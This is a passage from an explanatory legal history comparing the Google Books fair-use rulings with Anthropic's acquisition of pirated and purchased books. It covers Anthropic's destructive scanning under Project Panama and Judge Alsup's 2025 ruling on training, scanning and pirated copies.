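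Neither side disputed the facts, so Chin could rule without a trial. The Authors Guild's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2015), which later asked the Supreme Court to review the case, reprints his decision. Chin found that three of the four fair use factors favoured Google: the purpose of the use, the nature of the books (about 93% were non-fiction) and the effect on the market. The fourth, the amount copied, counted "slightly" against Google because it had scanned whole books.

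Chin also thought there could be "no doubt" that Google Books increased book sales. His evidence was that it linked to online bookshops, and that authors and librarians said it helped people find books. That makes extra sales plausible, but he cited no sales figures.

### A different purpose

Three appeal judges unanimously upheld Chin's decision in October 2015. Pierre Leval, who wrote their opinion, had helped shape the law he was applying. The Supreme Court drew on his 1990 Harvard Law Review article when it made "transformative" use central to the first fair-use factor in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, a 1994 case about a rap group's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman".

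Leval began his opinion by saying that the dispute "tests the boundaries of fair use". He readily found the search function highly transformative, but the snippets were a harder question because they showed people some of the authors' own words.

Leval began with the idea that a copier needs a reason to take from another person's work. A parodist has a good reason, because making fun of a song requires echoing it. Someone who borrows a famous tune to make fun of something else has a weaker case, since they could have written their own tune.

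Google copied the books to provide information about them. One of the three plaintiffs was Jim Bouton, a former New York Yankees pitcher who wrote the baseball book *Ball Four*. Google's *Brief in Opposition* (2016), its answer to the authors' petition, gives the example of a search for the player Steve Hovley, whose name appears 34 times in that book. People read *Ball Four* for Bouton's stories, but someone who searches for Hovley wants to know which books mention him. The search result is a fact about *Ball Four* that Bouton didn't write.

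The Second Circuit also approved of a Google tool that charts how often a word or phrase appears in books from different periods. Historians can use it to see when writers switched from "the United States are" to "the United States is".

Leval defended snippets on the ground that they add context a word count can't give. In his example, a search shows that a book uses the word "Einstein" 39 times. If a snippet then shows that Einstein is the author's cat, a reader interested in physics can skip the book.

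### Why profit did not defeat fair use

Google showed no advertisements to people using the book search and earned nothing when someone followed a link to buy a book. But the authors argued that the project brought in money indirectly by strengthening Google's hold on web search. Google's advertising revenue in 2011 was more than $36.5 billion.

The authors could also quote the Supreme Court's 1984 remark that every commercial use of copyrighted material is presumptively unfair. Leval called this remark "enormously overstated". Another appeals court had relied on it to rule against the rap group in *Campbell*, and the Supreme Court had reversed that decision.

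Google's profits did not rule out fair use, because its use was highly transformative and did not compete with the books. The more transformative a use is, the less its commercial side matters. Most newspapers, book reviewers and popular historians quote other people's work for money, so little fair use would be left if profit ruled it out. Leval added that non-profit copying isn't automatically fair either, because publishers of educational books would lose their income if every school could copy them freely.

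### Copying everything but showing little

The second factor, the nature of the books, made no difference. Leval described all three plaintiffs' books as factual, which seems to be a mistake, since Betty Miles's *The Trouble with Thirteen* is a children's novel. But he wrote that the result would have been the same for fiction.

The third factor is the amount copied. Google had copied every page, and Leval held that its search function required this. If Google had scanned only half of each book, a search would miss any word that appeared only in the other half, so a result of "not found" would not show that the word was absent from the book.

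Leval then asked how much of each book the public could see. Courts consider the amount copied, the third fair use factor, mainly because a long extract is more likely than a short one to replace the original. A complete copy that stays on Google's servers can't replace the book for readers who never see that copy. Chin had counted the full scans slightly against Google, but Leval found that the third factor was no obstacle.

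This made the limits on snippets very important. Google had built in several:

- A snippet is normally an eighth of a page, and its position on the page is fixed.
- A search for a term shows at most three snippets from a book. Repeating the search, even on another computer, brings up the same three.
- Only the first use of the term on a page counts.
- Google permanently withholds one snippet on every page, and one entire page in ten.
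- There are no snippets for dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a few lines might be all that someone needs. Copyright owners can also ask Google to remove snippets of their books.

For example, Google would divide a page of 24 lines into eight snippets of three lines each. Suppose it permanently withholds lines 10 to 12, and "whale" appears on lines 5 and 20. A search for "whale" can show lines 4 to 6, but not the mention on line 20.

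If the sentence about the whale continues on line 7, the reader can't scroll down to finish it. They have to guess a word that appears on lines 7 to 9 but not higher on the page, then search for it. They will see those lines only if this page is one of the three that Google shows for the new word. No search will show lines 10 to 12.

The table applies the same limits to a 300-page book with 24 lines on every page.

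| | Lines | Share of the book |
|---|---|---|
| Whole book | 7,200 | 100% |
| Permanently withheld | 1,530 | 21% |
| Visible in theory, through many different searches | 5,670 | 79% |
| Visible through one search term | 9 at most | About 0.1% |

The court's own figures were almost the same, with about 22% withheld and 78% visible in theory. The plaintiffs relied heavily on the 78%, but researchers hired by their lawyers searched the plaintiffs' books over several weeks and never reached even 16% of a book. In the 300-page example, reaching 16% would take at least 128 different search terms, even if no two terms brought up the same lines.

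Most of what the researchers found was also scattered and out of order. Leval pointed out that even a list of all the words in a book would be a poor substitute for the book if the words were in alphabetical order. He added that a continuous passage amounting to 16% of a book would raise "a very different question".

### Lost sales and lost licences

Under the fourth factor, harm to the market, Leval accepted that snippets would cost authors some sales. He imagined a student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. A search for "Roosevelt polio" finds a snippet of a 1981 biography that gives the year as 1921, so the student no longer needs the book. But the student has taken only a fact, and copyright protects only an author's wording. For readers who want the writing itself, buying the book is usually cheaper than paying someone to piece together snippets.

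An occasional lost sale was therefore not enough, and the harm had to be significant. Google told the Supreme Court that the authors had not shown a single lost sale in almost ten years. The three writers had testified that they had lost no sales, or knew of no harm to them.

The Authors Guild had argued in its petition that Google bore the burden of proof, and that Google presumably knew how many people clicked a link to buy a book after reading a snippet but had never produced the figures. This is a reasonable complaint. Neither side seems to have measured the effect on sales, so the court had to judge that effect mainly from how snippets worked.

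The authors also said that Google had deprived them of a market for licences, since it could have paid them for the right to make their books searchable. Leval answered that the licences they cited let people read substantial parts of a book. Google's search only gave information about the book, and copyright does not include a monopoly on such information.

The authors compared snippets to telephone ringtones, which also use a short piece of a copyrighted work and need a licence. Leval thought the comparison failed because people buy a ringtone to hear the best-loved part of a song, whereas a snippet shows whatever lines surround the search term.

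### Hackers and library copies

Leval took the risk of hacking more seriously. He wrote that a company that copied books for a good purpose might still lose its claim to fair use if it stored the copies so carelessly that thieves could put them online.

The evidence on security favoured Google, though. Google kept the scans on computers cut off from the public internet and protected them as it did its own confidential information. The authors' security expert praised Google's resources and engineers, and the authors could not point to any thefts. They quoted a 2012 filing in which Google warned investors that its security might fail, but the law required Google to disclose such risks, and Leval gave the warning little weight.

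The authors also objected to the copies that Google gave the libraries. Leval reasoned that a library could lawfully have scanned its own books to make them searchable, so it could also have Google scan them. If a library broke its promise to obey copyright law, the authors could sue it, and possibly Google too if Google had known about the misuse or encouraged it. But they had no evidence that any library had broken its promise, and Leval called the danger "sheer speculation".

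### The authors' petition to the Supreme Court

On 31 December 2015, the Authors Guild and the three writers asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Well-known writers, including Margaret Atwood and Ursula Le Guin, supported them in *Brief for Authors Malcolm Gladwell, J.M. Coetzee, Margaret Atwood, Ursula Le Guin* (Gladwell, Coetzee and colleagues, 2016). But a rival authors' group, Authors Alliance (2016), criticised the Guild for refusing to accept that copying for a different purpose could be fair.

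The petition mainly argued that Google had created nothing new. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court had asked whether a copier added "new expression, meaning, or message". The rap group in that case had changed the song, whereas Google copied books word for word. The petition also cited a 2003 ruling against Video Pipeline, whose searchable database of two-minute clips from Disney films, with links to shops, sounds a lot like Google Books.

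Google replied that the clips served the same purpose as Disney's own trailers and could replace them, while snippets did not replace anything the authors sold. It added that other courts had approved unaltered copies, such as thumbnails in image search results. Google's argument was stronger, because Section 107 gives "multiple copies for classroom use" as an example of a purpose that can be fair, and a teacher who photocopies a page adds no new expression to it.

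The authors' stronger argument was that if judges approve copying because it is useful to the public, a company that copies millions of books may be safer than one that copies a few, since a bigger collection is more useful. The authors said they didn't want to close Google Books, only to make Google get a licence like anyone else. They thought Congress should decide whether a company could do without one.

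Google answered that Leval had considered all four factors and hadn't treated usefulness as enough. His opinion supports this, since he wrote that even a transformative use can fail if it reveals too much of the original. Google also could not have bought licences for orphan works. Still, the ruling let Google scan many other books without permission from owners it could have asked.

The petition also called the library copies a form of "currency" that Google exchanged for access to the books. The authors compared Google to a copy shop that had sold students packs of photocopied extracts. In 1996 an appeals court refused to let the shop rely on its customers' educational purposes. Google replied that the libraries owned the books it scanned, whereas the students had not owned the books the shop copied.

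Leval had said that authors could sue a library that misused its scans. The authors objected that many of the libraries belonged to state institutions, which are immune from claims for damages in federal court. This was a weakness in his argument, but it was not evidence that any library had misused a scan.

Finally, the authors warned that other companies would build their own databases with weaker security. But Leval's ruling would not automatically protect those companies, because it relied on evidence about Google's own precautions.

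On 18 April 2016, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, as Fortune's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Google Book-Scanning Case* (2016) reported. The Court gave no reasons, as is customary, and Justice Elena Kagan took no part, according to Publishers Weekly's *Supreme Court Rejects Google Books Appeal*. The Authors Guild called the 2015 ruling an "unprecedented expansion" of fair use in *Supreme Court Declines to Review Fair Use Finding in Decade-Long Book Copying* (2016).

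The refusal ended the lawsuit, but it didn't mean the Supreme Court agreed with Leval. His opinion bound only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, though judges elsewhere could choose to follow it.

### What the ruling left open

Leval repeatedly limited his approval to Google Books as it worked at the time, with phrases such as "at least as presently structured". If Google began to show longer passages, the authors could argue that the ruling no longer applied.

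The case was about search, snippets and library copies. Leval approved of counting words across millions of books, but he didn't consider whether a company could use books to train a model that writes text of its own.

The authors came closest to that question when they complained about what Google called "non-display" uses, in which its engineers worked with the text and the public saw none of it. The Authors Guild quoted a 2008 suggestion that the scans might help Google build translation and voice recognition software. In *Guild Bolsters Case Before Court Decides Whether to Review Google Ruling* (2016), the Guild called Google's comparison of its project to a card catalogue a "red herring", partly because Google also used the books internally for its own business. In its answer to the petition, Google defended the full scans as necessary for search and snippets, and did not discuss the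 internal uses separately. Leval had not ruled on them separately either.

Leval also distinguished a search index from an e-book. He repeated the HathiTrust ruling's point that a novel recast as an e-book is a derivative work, and added that the authors' claim would have been "strong" if Google had made its digitised books available to the public. In 2025, Judge Alsup faced the related question of whether Anthropic could replace its printed books with digital copies.

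## 2021 to 2025: how Anthropic came to buy, cut and discard books

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021, a little over five years after Leval's ruling for Google. Within weeks the company was collecting books, at first by downloading pirated copies rather than borrowing books from libraries, as Google had, or buying them.

### The pirated downloads

Judge Alsup gave the main figures in his *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He added detail a month later in his *Order on Class Certification* (2025), where he decided which authors and publishers could sue as a group.

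| Collection | Date | Copies | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | January or February 2021 | 196,640 | Download of a ready-made package of book texts |
| Library Genesis (LibGen) | June 2021 | At least 5 million | BitTorrent |
| Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) | July 2022 | At least 2 million | BitTorrent, leaving out books already in LibGen |

Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3 and LibGen himself. Alsup wrote that Mann knew both were pirated. Cognella, an academic publisher, is suing Anthropic separately, and its *Complaint* (2026) traces Books3 to Bibliotik, an invitation-only site for sharing pirated e-books. Shawn Presser, who compiled Books3, said he wanted to let other developers do what only OpenAI could do at the time.

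By mid-2021 the US government was shutting down pirate libraries that ran from a central site. So Mann used BitTorrent, which downloads pieces of a file from many other people's computers and reassembles them.

Cognella alleges that Mann discussed the LibGen download beforehand with other senior people at Anthropic, including chief executive Dario Amodei. It also says, citing Mann's testimony, that Amodei called LibGen "sketchy" and that an Anthropic team had described it as a "blatant violation of copyright". Cognella is seeking damages and chose quotations that help its case, but they come from sworn evidence.

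The third collection, PiLiMi, was a copy of the pirate site Z-Library, which had grown out of LibGen. When PiLiMi became available, Mann messaged his colleagues "just in time!" and one replied "zlibrary my beloved". It contained about seven million books, but Anthropic's engineers compared its list with the books they already had and took only the two million that were missing.

The total of more than seven million is a count of copies, and the number of different titles was smaller. Neither side worked out the full overlap between the three collections. Anthropic's expert checked 82 popular titles and found between 65 and 78 of them in each.

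These facts were never tested at trial. Alsup accepted the authors' version of events about the pirated copies because Anthropic had asked for a ruling without a trial. The basic numbers were not really in doubt, though, and he wrote that there was "no question" about the five million LibGen files.

Anthropic could have bought books from the start, Alsup found, but preferred to avoid what Amodei called the "legal/practice/business slog".

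### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's staff later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". They stopped using the files for training but didn't delete them.

According to Alsup's class certification order, the models took a "performance hit" once the pirated books were gone. To recover, Anthropic wanted books that were at least as good, a standard called "old-books quality" in an internal document. Amodei and the head of training discussed the cost of buying every book in LibGen and how likely any given title was to be for sale.

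The purchasing staff then built a database of books that Anthropic wanted but had not yet bought. Alsup raised the possibility that this list matched the catalogue of LibGen, a pirate library. If it did, Anthropic used that catalogue to choose which books to buy.

Anthropic meant to buy each title only once, partly to save money. It had also found that when the same text appeared several times in the training data, the model memorised it and performed less well. The buyers therefore needed good records of what they already had.

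Old print books were also attractive because they predate chatbots and so can't contain text that one wrote. By 2024 a growing share of the web was AI-written text, and a model trained on too much of it can deteriorate, a problem known as model collapse. *Project Panama* (Saueurs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's planning documents mention this problem as a reason for using books.

### Tom Turvey and the publishers

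In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. His task was to get "all the books in the world" while avoiding as much of the "slog" as possible.

Google, Turvey's former employer, had borrowed books from libraries to scan. Anthropic employees also discussed approaching libraries, according to a Washington Post report on the court files, part of which Price (2026) reproduces in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*. They considered the New York Public Library, one of Google's first five partners, or "a new library that is chronically underfunded", as well as the Strand, a large second-hand bookshop in New York. A document about a meeting in March 2024 described the Strand as "interested in providing used books".

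The Strand says it never sold Anthropic any books. Lit Hub's *Anthropic didn't want us to know that they were destroying millions* lists the shop and libraries among the places where Anthropic spent its money. The Post found only that Anthropic had considered these sources, and could not tell which, if any, Anthropic used.

In spring 2024 Turvey also sent "an email or two" to major publishers to ask about licences for AI training, but he let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had kept talking, because another large technology company soon did so with one major publisher. According to a later court filing quoted by Cognella, licensing was not "a practical approach".

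Both views have some merit. Some publishers were willing to sell. Cognella points out that Microsoft paid Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, an initial $10 million to use its content in AI systems, and that Wiley made a deal with an unnamed technology company in 2024. But a handful of such deals would not have brought Anthropic close to all the world's books. Google's failed settlement had shown that the copyright owners of many out-of-print books are hard to trace.

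Buying second-hand avoids that problem. The buyer deals with whoever is selling the book, and doesn't need to know who owns the copyright or whether that person is still alive. The author earns nothing from the resale, since any royalty came from the first sale.

Anthropic was already discussing used books in March, a month after Turvey arrived, so it does not seem to have made a long effort to get licences first.

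### The Project Panama memo

The best-known document from the lawsuit is an internal planning memo that became public in January 2026, when a judge unsealed a large batch of files. Anthropic wrote in it, "Project Panama is our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world," and "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this."

*Anthropic“巴拿马计划”曝光！数百万旧书被切脊喂给ASI* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, dates the memo to 13 April 2024, which would be about two months after Anthropic hired Turvey. It also reports that Anthropic described "Panama" as a "soft" code name, chosen because the company wanted to keep the work quiet. The article isn't reliable on every number, as it gives about 183,000 books for Books3 where the court found 196,640.

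Anthropic's target was "all the books in the world". *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic's Plan to Scan Every Book* (Hershberger, 2026) reports that Anthropic internally estimated this at about 130 million unique books, the same figure Google had published in 2010. Anthropic bought "millions", in Alsup's words. Even nine million would be only about 7% of the total.

The exact number is not public. Hershberger describes the released documents as "unredacted and less-redacted", so some passages remain blacked out.

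### From the bookseller to the PDF

Turvey and his team emailed large book distributors and retailers about buying print copies in bulk for what Anthropic called its "research library". The Post reported that Anthropic often ordered tens of thousands of books at a time, and that the sellers included the used-book companies Better World Books in the United States and World of Books in Britain.

Anthropic paid outside companies to cut and scan the books. The court files describe the equipment in some detail, and Futurism quotes several phrases from them. Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* describes the same steps more briefly.

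1. A "hydraulic powered cutting machine" cut off the spine. This removed the glue or stitching, and the book became a stack of loose sheets.
2. Workers trimmed the sheets to a size that the scanners could take.
3. The sheets went through "high speed, high quality, production level scanners".
4. The contractor produced a PDF of the book, with an image of each page and text that a computer could read. For paperbacks, the file also included the front and back covers.
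5. Anthropic entered the book in its own catalogue, with details such as those a library would record.
6. The contractor discarded the paper. Under the plan, a recycling company would collect it.

Both sides in the lawsuit agreed that contractors stripped the bindings, cut the pages, scanned them and threw the originals away. It is slightly less certain that the originals were recycled, because that detail comes from a description of how the work would be done, but it would be odd to skip recycling with millions of books to dispose of.

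Most of the engineering in Google's scanning centres existed because a bound book doesn't lie flat. Loose sheets avoid this problem because they have no groove in the middle. They also don't need an operator to turn them, so no thumb covers the text.

*Why Anthropic Burned the Books*, an opinion piece from a bindery called Castalia Library, defends cutting books on the grounds that destructive scanning is faster, cheaper and sharper. The bindery itself cuts up old books to make new leather-bound editions. The piece compares 1,200 dots per inch for destructive scanning with 300 for scanning that leaves the book whole, which is 16 times as many dots in the same area. That may well be true of the bindery's own work, where the aim is to reprint the page, but it isn't evidence of the resolution Anthropic used. A file meant for training needs only enough detail for the software to recognise the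 letters.

The bindery also rebinds the books it cuts, and says they are often in better condition than before. So a book can still be kept after its spine is cut off. But rebinding millions of used paperbacks would have cost a great deal, and Anthropic had no use for them afterwards.

Bad scans were harder to fix in Anthropic's process than in Google's. If a Google scan has a missing or blurred page, the library usually still has the book and someone can photograph the page again. Once Anthropic's contractor had thrown the paper away, Anthropic could fix a bad scan only by finding and buying another copy.

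### Some books for training, every book for the library

Anthropic's engineers chose which scanned books to use in training Claude. They first looked through the collection, by opening individual books or using software, to see what languages the books were in, what they were about and whether the authors were well known. They then copied the groups of books they thought would work best into a "data mix", the combination of texts used to train a particular model.

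Alsup gives the example of two groups of scanned books that went into the mixes for two models. Each group was "just a fraction" of all the books Anthropic had scanned. The engineers tried more books, fewer books and different books, and compared the results.

Anthropic made a working copy of each chosen book and removed things like page numbers and repeated headers. It left the original PDFs in place. It planned to "store everything forever" and saw "no compelling reason to delete a book", even one it had decided never to use for training. Alsup found that hundreds of engineers could access the files. Some wanted to search for particular books, and Anthropic built better tools for this.

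Much about this stage is still unknown. Anthropic gave the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet showing which datasets went into which models, then took it back in April 2025. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz v. Anthropic parties fight over production of datasets spreadsheet* (2025), a post on a blog about AI lawsuits, describes the resulting dispute. Anthropic also resisted handing over the scanned books. It told the court that it had "sourced, scanned, and created" the collection itself, and that no other AI company had access to it.

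That gives some idea of how much Anthropic valued the scans. Any competitor could download LibGen, but none could download these.

### How fast the contractor had to work

According to one document, Anthropic wanted "an experienced document scanning services vendor" to convert between 500,000 and two million books in six months. Lit Hub describes this as part of a proposal sent to vendors, while Saueurs attributes the wording to a vendor that later got the work. Saueurs misdates the settlement and the unsealing of the files, so Lit Hub may be more reliable. In either case, the figure is how many books Anthropic wanted scanned, not how many were scanned.

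The table shows how many of Google's page-turning stations it would have taken to do the same job. It assumes that:

- the average book has 300 pages;
- six months is 182 days, with no days off;
- each station handles 1,000 pages an hour, the rate that James Somers reported for Google;
- each station runs for eight hours a day without a break.

| | Lower figure | Upper figure |
|---|---|---|
| Books in six months | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |
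| Books a day | About 2,750 | About 11,000 |
| Pages a day | About 820,000 | About 3.3 million |
| Page-turning stations needed | About 100 | About 410 |

The lower figure, 500,000 books over 182 days, is about 2,750 books a day. At 300 pages each, that is roughly 820,000 pages a day. One station handles 8,000 pages in an eight-hour day, so the job needs about 103 stations.

If the operators had weekends off, leaving 130 working days, the estimate would rise to about 145 to 575 stations. If they worked in three shifts around the clock, it would fall to about 35 to 140.

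The centre that scanned Stanford's books for Google had "a few dozen" stations. If that means about 36, Anthropic would have needed three to eleven centres of that size. Longreads' *Rolling Down the Highway with the Sum Total of Human Knowledge* (2017) quotes Somers as saying the stations stood in rows six to eight feet apart, so the buildings would also have had to be large.

The phrase "high speed" is too vague to show how many scanners would do the same work with loose sheets. If, for illustration, one machine took 100 sheets a minute and read both sides, it would scan 12,000 pages an hour, as many as twelve of Google's stations, and finish a 300-page book in a minute and a half. Between nine and 35 such machines could then handle the whole order. The saving in labour would be smaller than the scanner speed suggests, because someone would still have to unpack the books, cut them, load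 the sheets and clear the jams.

Anthropic probably came close to the pace it had asked for. According to the Post, it bought and cut up millions of books within about a year. Two million books in a year is about 5,500 a day, within the range in the table. This is a rough check, because "millions" could mean considerably more than two million, and Anthropic used more than one scanning company.

Google scanned about 25 million books in just over a decade, or roughly two million a year. Anthropic was three years old when it made its proposal, and the upper figure works out to four million books a year, about twice Google's average, though Google scanned far more books in total.

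### What it cost

*Torching the Modern-Day Library of Alexandria* estimates that Google's scanning cost about $16 a book. The public figures for Anthropic are much vaguer. Alsup wrote that the company spent "many millions of dollars" on buying books, and Anthropic told the court that compiling its scanned collection had cost tens of millions.

"Tens of millions" of dollars for "millions" of books allows a wide range of prices per book. If Anthropic spent $50 million, it paid $10 each for five million books or $25 each for two million. Google's $16 per book falls between the two, so it isn't possible to say which company paid less.

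The two companies' figures also cover different things. Anthropic had to buy every book, and its figure appears to include the purchase and the scanning. Google borrowed its books for free but had to build its own machines, employ people to turn the pages, and send the books back. Somers's figure is an estimate and covers a period when wages and prices were lower.

The labour is easier to compare. Turning the pages of two million 300-page books at 1,000 pages an hour would take 600,000 hours. Feeding the same pages through the imaginary scanner from the last section would take 50,000 hours. A company that cuts up its books has to buy them once, but it then needs less labour to scan each page.

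### Why cutting suits some books and not others

Whether it makes sense to cut up a book depends mainly on who owns it, what it would sell for and how many other copies there are.

Google had to keep the books intact because it had promised to return them. It couldn't have persuaded Michigan to lend seven million volumes if it had planned to return them as loose pages. The libraries also held many old books that would have been difficult or impossible to replace.

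The buyer of a used bestseller, by contrast, can do what they like with it, and the copy may be worth less than the time an operator would spend turning its pages. Recycling one copy out of hundreds of thousands also doesn't stop anyone from reading the book. Stuart Manley, who runs the second-hand bookshop Barter Books in northern England, made much the same point when he said, in comments that 新智元 reports, that the world doesn't need five million copies of *The Da Vinci Code*. He was talking about the recent rush of bulk orders for old books in general, and the customer he described was a Canadian company, not Anthropic.

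Anthropic wanted one copy of every title, and popular novels are a small part of any list of 130 million. 新智元 also reports that the unsealed files include an instruction to give priority to "less common" books. That may only mean books like a forgotten textbook with a few thousand copies still in circulation. But the fewer copies of a book there are, the harder it is to justify cutting one up, and a buyer who orders tens of thousands of books at a time is unlikely to check how rare each one is.

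## June 2025: why a judge held Anthropic's scanning lawful

Novelist Andrea Bartz and non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024, about six months after the company hired Tom Turvey to find it books. Anthropic had pirated at least two books by each plaintiff, and had bought and scanned all nine books in the case.

Anthropic asked Judge Alsup of the Northern District of California to rule on fair use before he decided whether the three plaintiffs could represent other authors. He issued the fair use ruling on 23 June 2025.

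### One use or several

Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for a single purpose, to train language models. If that was true and training was fair use, every step toward training would be fair use too, including the pirated downloads. The authors replied that Anthropic had used the books for at least two purposes, to build a permanent library and to train models on parts of it.

Alsup agreed with the authors, relying on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince. Under that decision, a court looks at what the copier actually did with a work, regardless of intent, and judges each use separately. Anthropic had kept books it had decided never to use for training, so it wasn't keeping the whole library for that purpose.

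He also separated the books Anthropic had bought from those it had pirated. The table shows how he applied the four fair use factors.

| Factor | Training | Scanning purchased books | Keeping pirated books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Favours Anthropic | Favours Anthropic | Favours the authors |
| Nature of the books | Favours the authors | Slightly favours the authors | Favours the authors |
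| Amount copied | Favours Anthropic | Favours Anthropic | Favours the authors |
| Effect on the market | Favours Anthropic | Neutral | Favours the authors |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup did not rule on the copies that engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training, because Anthropic had revealed too little about those copies.

### Training

Alsup called training "quintessentially transformative". To train a model, Anthropic copied each chosen book many times, and Alsup assumed that the finished model also contained a compressed copy. He treated all these copies as part of the same use.

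Alsup compared the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer. The reader may have to pay for a book, but nobody charges them again each time they remember it or borrow a technique from it. The authors answered that computers shouldn't have the same freedom as people. They cited a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had used a rival's legal research system to train a tool for finding court opinions. Alsup thought that case was different, because Ross's tool did the same job as the rival's system and didn't write anything new.

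The authors did not claim that Claude had ever given users an infringing copy of their books. Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and the public, which Alsup likened to Google's limits on snippets. He wrote that the authors could bring a new case if infringing text ever reached users.

The authors also predicted an explosion of books competing with their own. Alsup assumed they were right but said teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same effect, and that copyright doesn't protect authors from competition. This comparison plays down the difference in scale, since no school can produce text as fast as a language model.

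### The pirated copies

Anthropic's own lawyer made one of the best arguments against the pirated library, telling Alsup that "you can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and then take any textbook you want. Alsup agreed and applied this reasoning to Anthropic.

The judge doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it used the file for training and deleted it immediately. He didn't need to decide that, because Anthropic had kept the files for any use that might come up. He said his decision rested on the company having built a library from stolen copies in place of paid ones, not on its bad faith.

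Anthropic argued that it could have obtained the books without paying the authors, by borrowing them from a library, as Google did, or by buying them second-hand. Alsup replied that it had done neither.

This exchange shows that the legality of the copies did not depend on whether Anthropic paid the authors, who earned nothing from either used or pirated copies. But someone had normally paid for a used book when it was new, and once Anthropic bought it, nobody else could have that copy, whereas a pirated file was an extra copy.

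Lawyers still disagree about whether to treat the source of the books as a separate issue. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI, Sag (2026) argues that getting training material from "unsavory sources" matters to the market factor but is "not a distinct use". In the same litigation, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that knowing use of pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use, and that OpenAI is wrong to rely on Alsup's ruling.

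### The format change, step by step

Anthropic said that its scanning was fair because it needed the scans for training. Alsup rejected this reason and gave a narrower one, which has nothing to do with AI:

1. Anthropic bought the paper book "fair and square". Under the first sale rule it could keep the book or dispose of it, so it was already entitled to a permanent copy for its library.
2. It replaced the paper with a scan and destroyed the paper. It had one library copy before and one afterwards.
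3. The scan took up less space, and staff could search it. Alsup reasoned that neither advantage came from the author's creative work. The bulk of a book is a physical property of the object, and a search provides information about the text.
4. Anthropic kept the scan to itself. Alsup saw no evidence that it had shown, shared or sold the scans to anyone outside the company.
5. The law should therefore treat the scan as if it were the paper book, still sitting in Anthropic's library.

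Suppose an engineering firm buys a manual, scans it, shreds the paper and lets its engineers read the file. The firm paid for one copy and still has one. If it then sends the file to another firm, there are two copies, and Alsup's reasoning no longer applies.

The judge's reason does not depend on training, so it also applies to scans that Anthropic never used to train a model. It could even help a company that scans books only to save shelf space. It does not help a company that never bought the books it scanned.

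Alsup accepted that Anthropic was a business and had benefited from the scanning, but he gave more weight to whether it had taken anything that the Copyright Act reserves to authors. The Act gives them control over reproducing their work, adapting it and distributing copies. Anthropic had reproduced the books, but Alsup considered the case unusual because each new copy entirely replaced an old one. Anthropic had not distributed any copies, and he found no adaptation because the words stayed the same.

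### Microfilm, video recorders and Napster

Alsup supported this reasoning with three earlier cases.

In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, scientists at the oil company Texaco had copied articles from journals the company bought for its central library and kept the copies in personal files at their desks. Texaco lost in 1992. The judge, Pierre Leval, who later wrote the Google ruling, remarked that copying articles onto microfilm to save space might have been a persuasive transformative use. Anthropic's scanning resembles the microfilm more than the desk copies. Leval's remark therefore supports Alsup, but it doesn't settle the question because Texaco hadn't made microfilm copies.

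The second case was *Sony v. Universal City Studios*, in which film studios tried to hold Sony responsible for copying by owners of its Betamax video recorder. In 1984 the Supreme Court decided that people could record a television programme to watch later. The viewer made a complete copy, but already had permission to see the programme, and the Court didn't expect most people to pass their recordings on. Anthropic was likewise making more convenient versions of books it already had.

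Alsup took from the Google case the point that digitising a printed book can be transformative if it reveals information about the book. This supports searchability as a justification for Anthropic's scanning, but it supports storage less, because Google didn't scan library books to save space.

Alsup contrasted all three with *A&M Records v. Napster*. Napster, a file-sharing service, defended some of the copying as "space-shifting", meaning that people were only moving music they owned to a more convenient place. A federal appeals court in California rejected that defence in 2001 because Napster's users were also making the music available to strangers. Alsup noted that Napster had increased the number of copies by "millions", while Anthropic's scanning had not increased it.

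### How destroying the books helped Anthropic

Alsup concluded that Anthropic's scanning was "even more clearly transformative" than the copying in *Texaco*, *Sony* or the Google case, because in those cases the number of copies went up by at least one.

Anthropic's destruction of the books it scanned later angered many people, but it strengthened the company's legal position because each scan replaced a paper copy instead of adding another. When Anthropic scanned a used novel, it destroyed the paper copy and kept a PDF. Google returned the books it scanned to the libraries, which most readers would count in its favour, but this left more copies in existence. When it scanned a library's only copy of the same novel, the result was three copies: the library's book, Google's scan, and the scan the library could download.

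Alsup didn't say that Anthropic had destroyed the books for this reason. Cutting them up was also a fast way to scan them.

Counting copies is an odd way to measure how transformative a use is. Courts usually ask whether the copy has a different purpose from the original, and by that test Google's case looks stronger. Its scans let the public search millions of books at once, whereas a PDF in Anthropic's library served much the same purpose as the printed book, with search added. The number of copies seems more relevant to lost sales. Alsup's argument makes more sense as a version of *Sony*, in which the Supreme Court asked whether home recording took anything that rightfully belonged to the copyright owner. That decision came before courts used "transformative" as a technical term.

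The claim that Anthropic added no copies is true only of the purchased library. The company admitted that it had copied books for training so many times that even estimating the number would be impractical, and Alsup relied on his separate ruling on training to cover those copies. Anthropic's scanning contractors may have made extra copies too, but neither side raised the issue.

### The two rulings side by side

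The table compares the ruling on Google's Library Project with Alsup's ruling on the purchased books. It leaves out training and the pirated copies.

| | Google, 2015 | Anthropic's purchased books, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the books | Borrowed from libraries | Bought, often used |
| Payment to authors | None for the loans | None for used copies |
| Purpose of the use | Search, and information about books: highly transformative | Storage and search within the company: transformative |
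| Profit motive | Not enough to defeat fair use | Not enough to defeat fair use |
| Nature of the books | Made no difference | Slightly against fair use |
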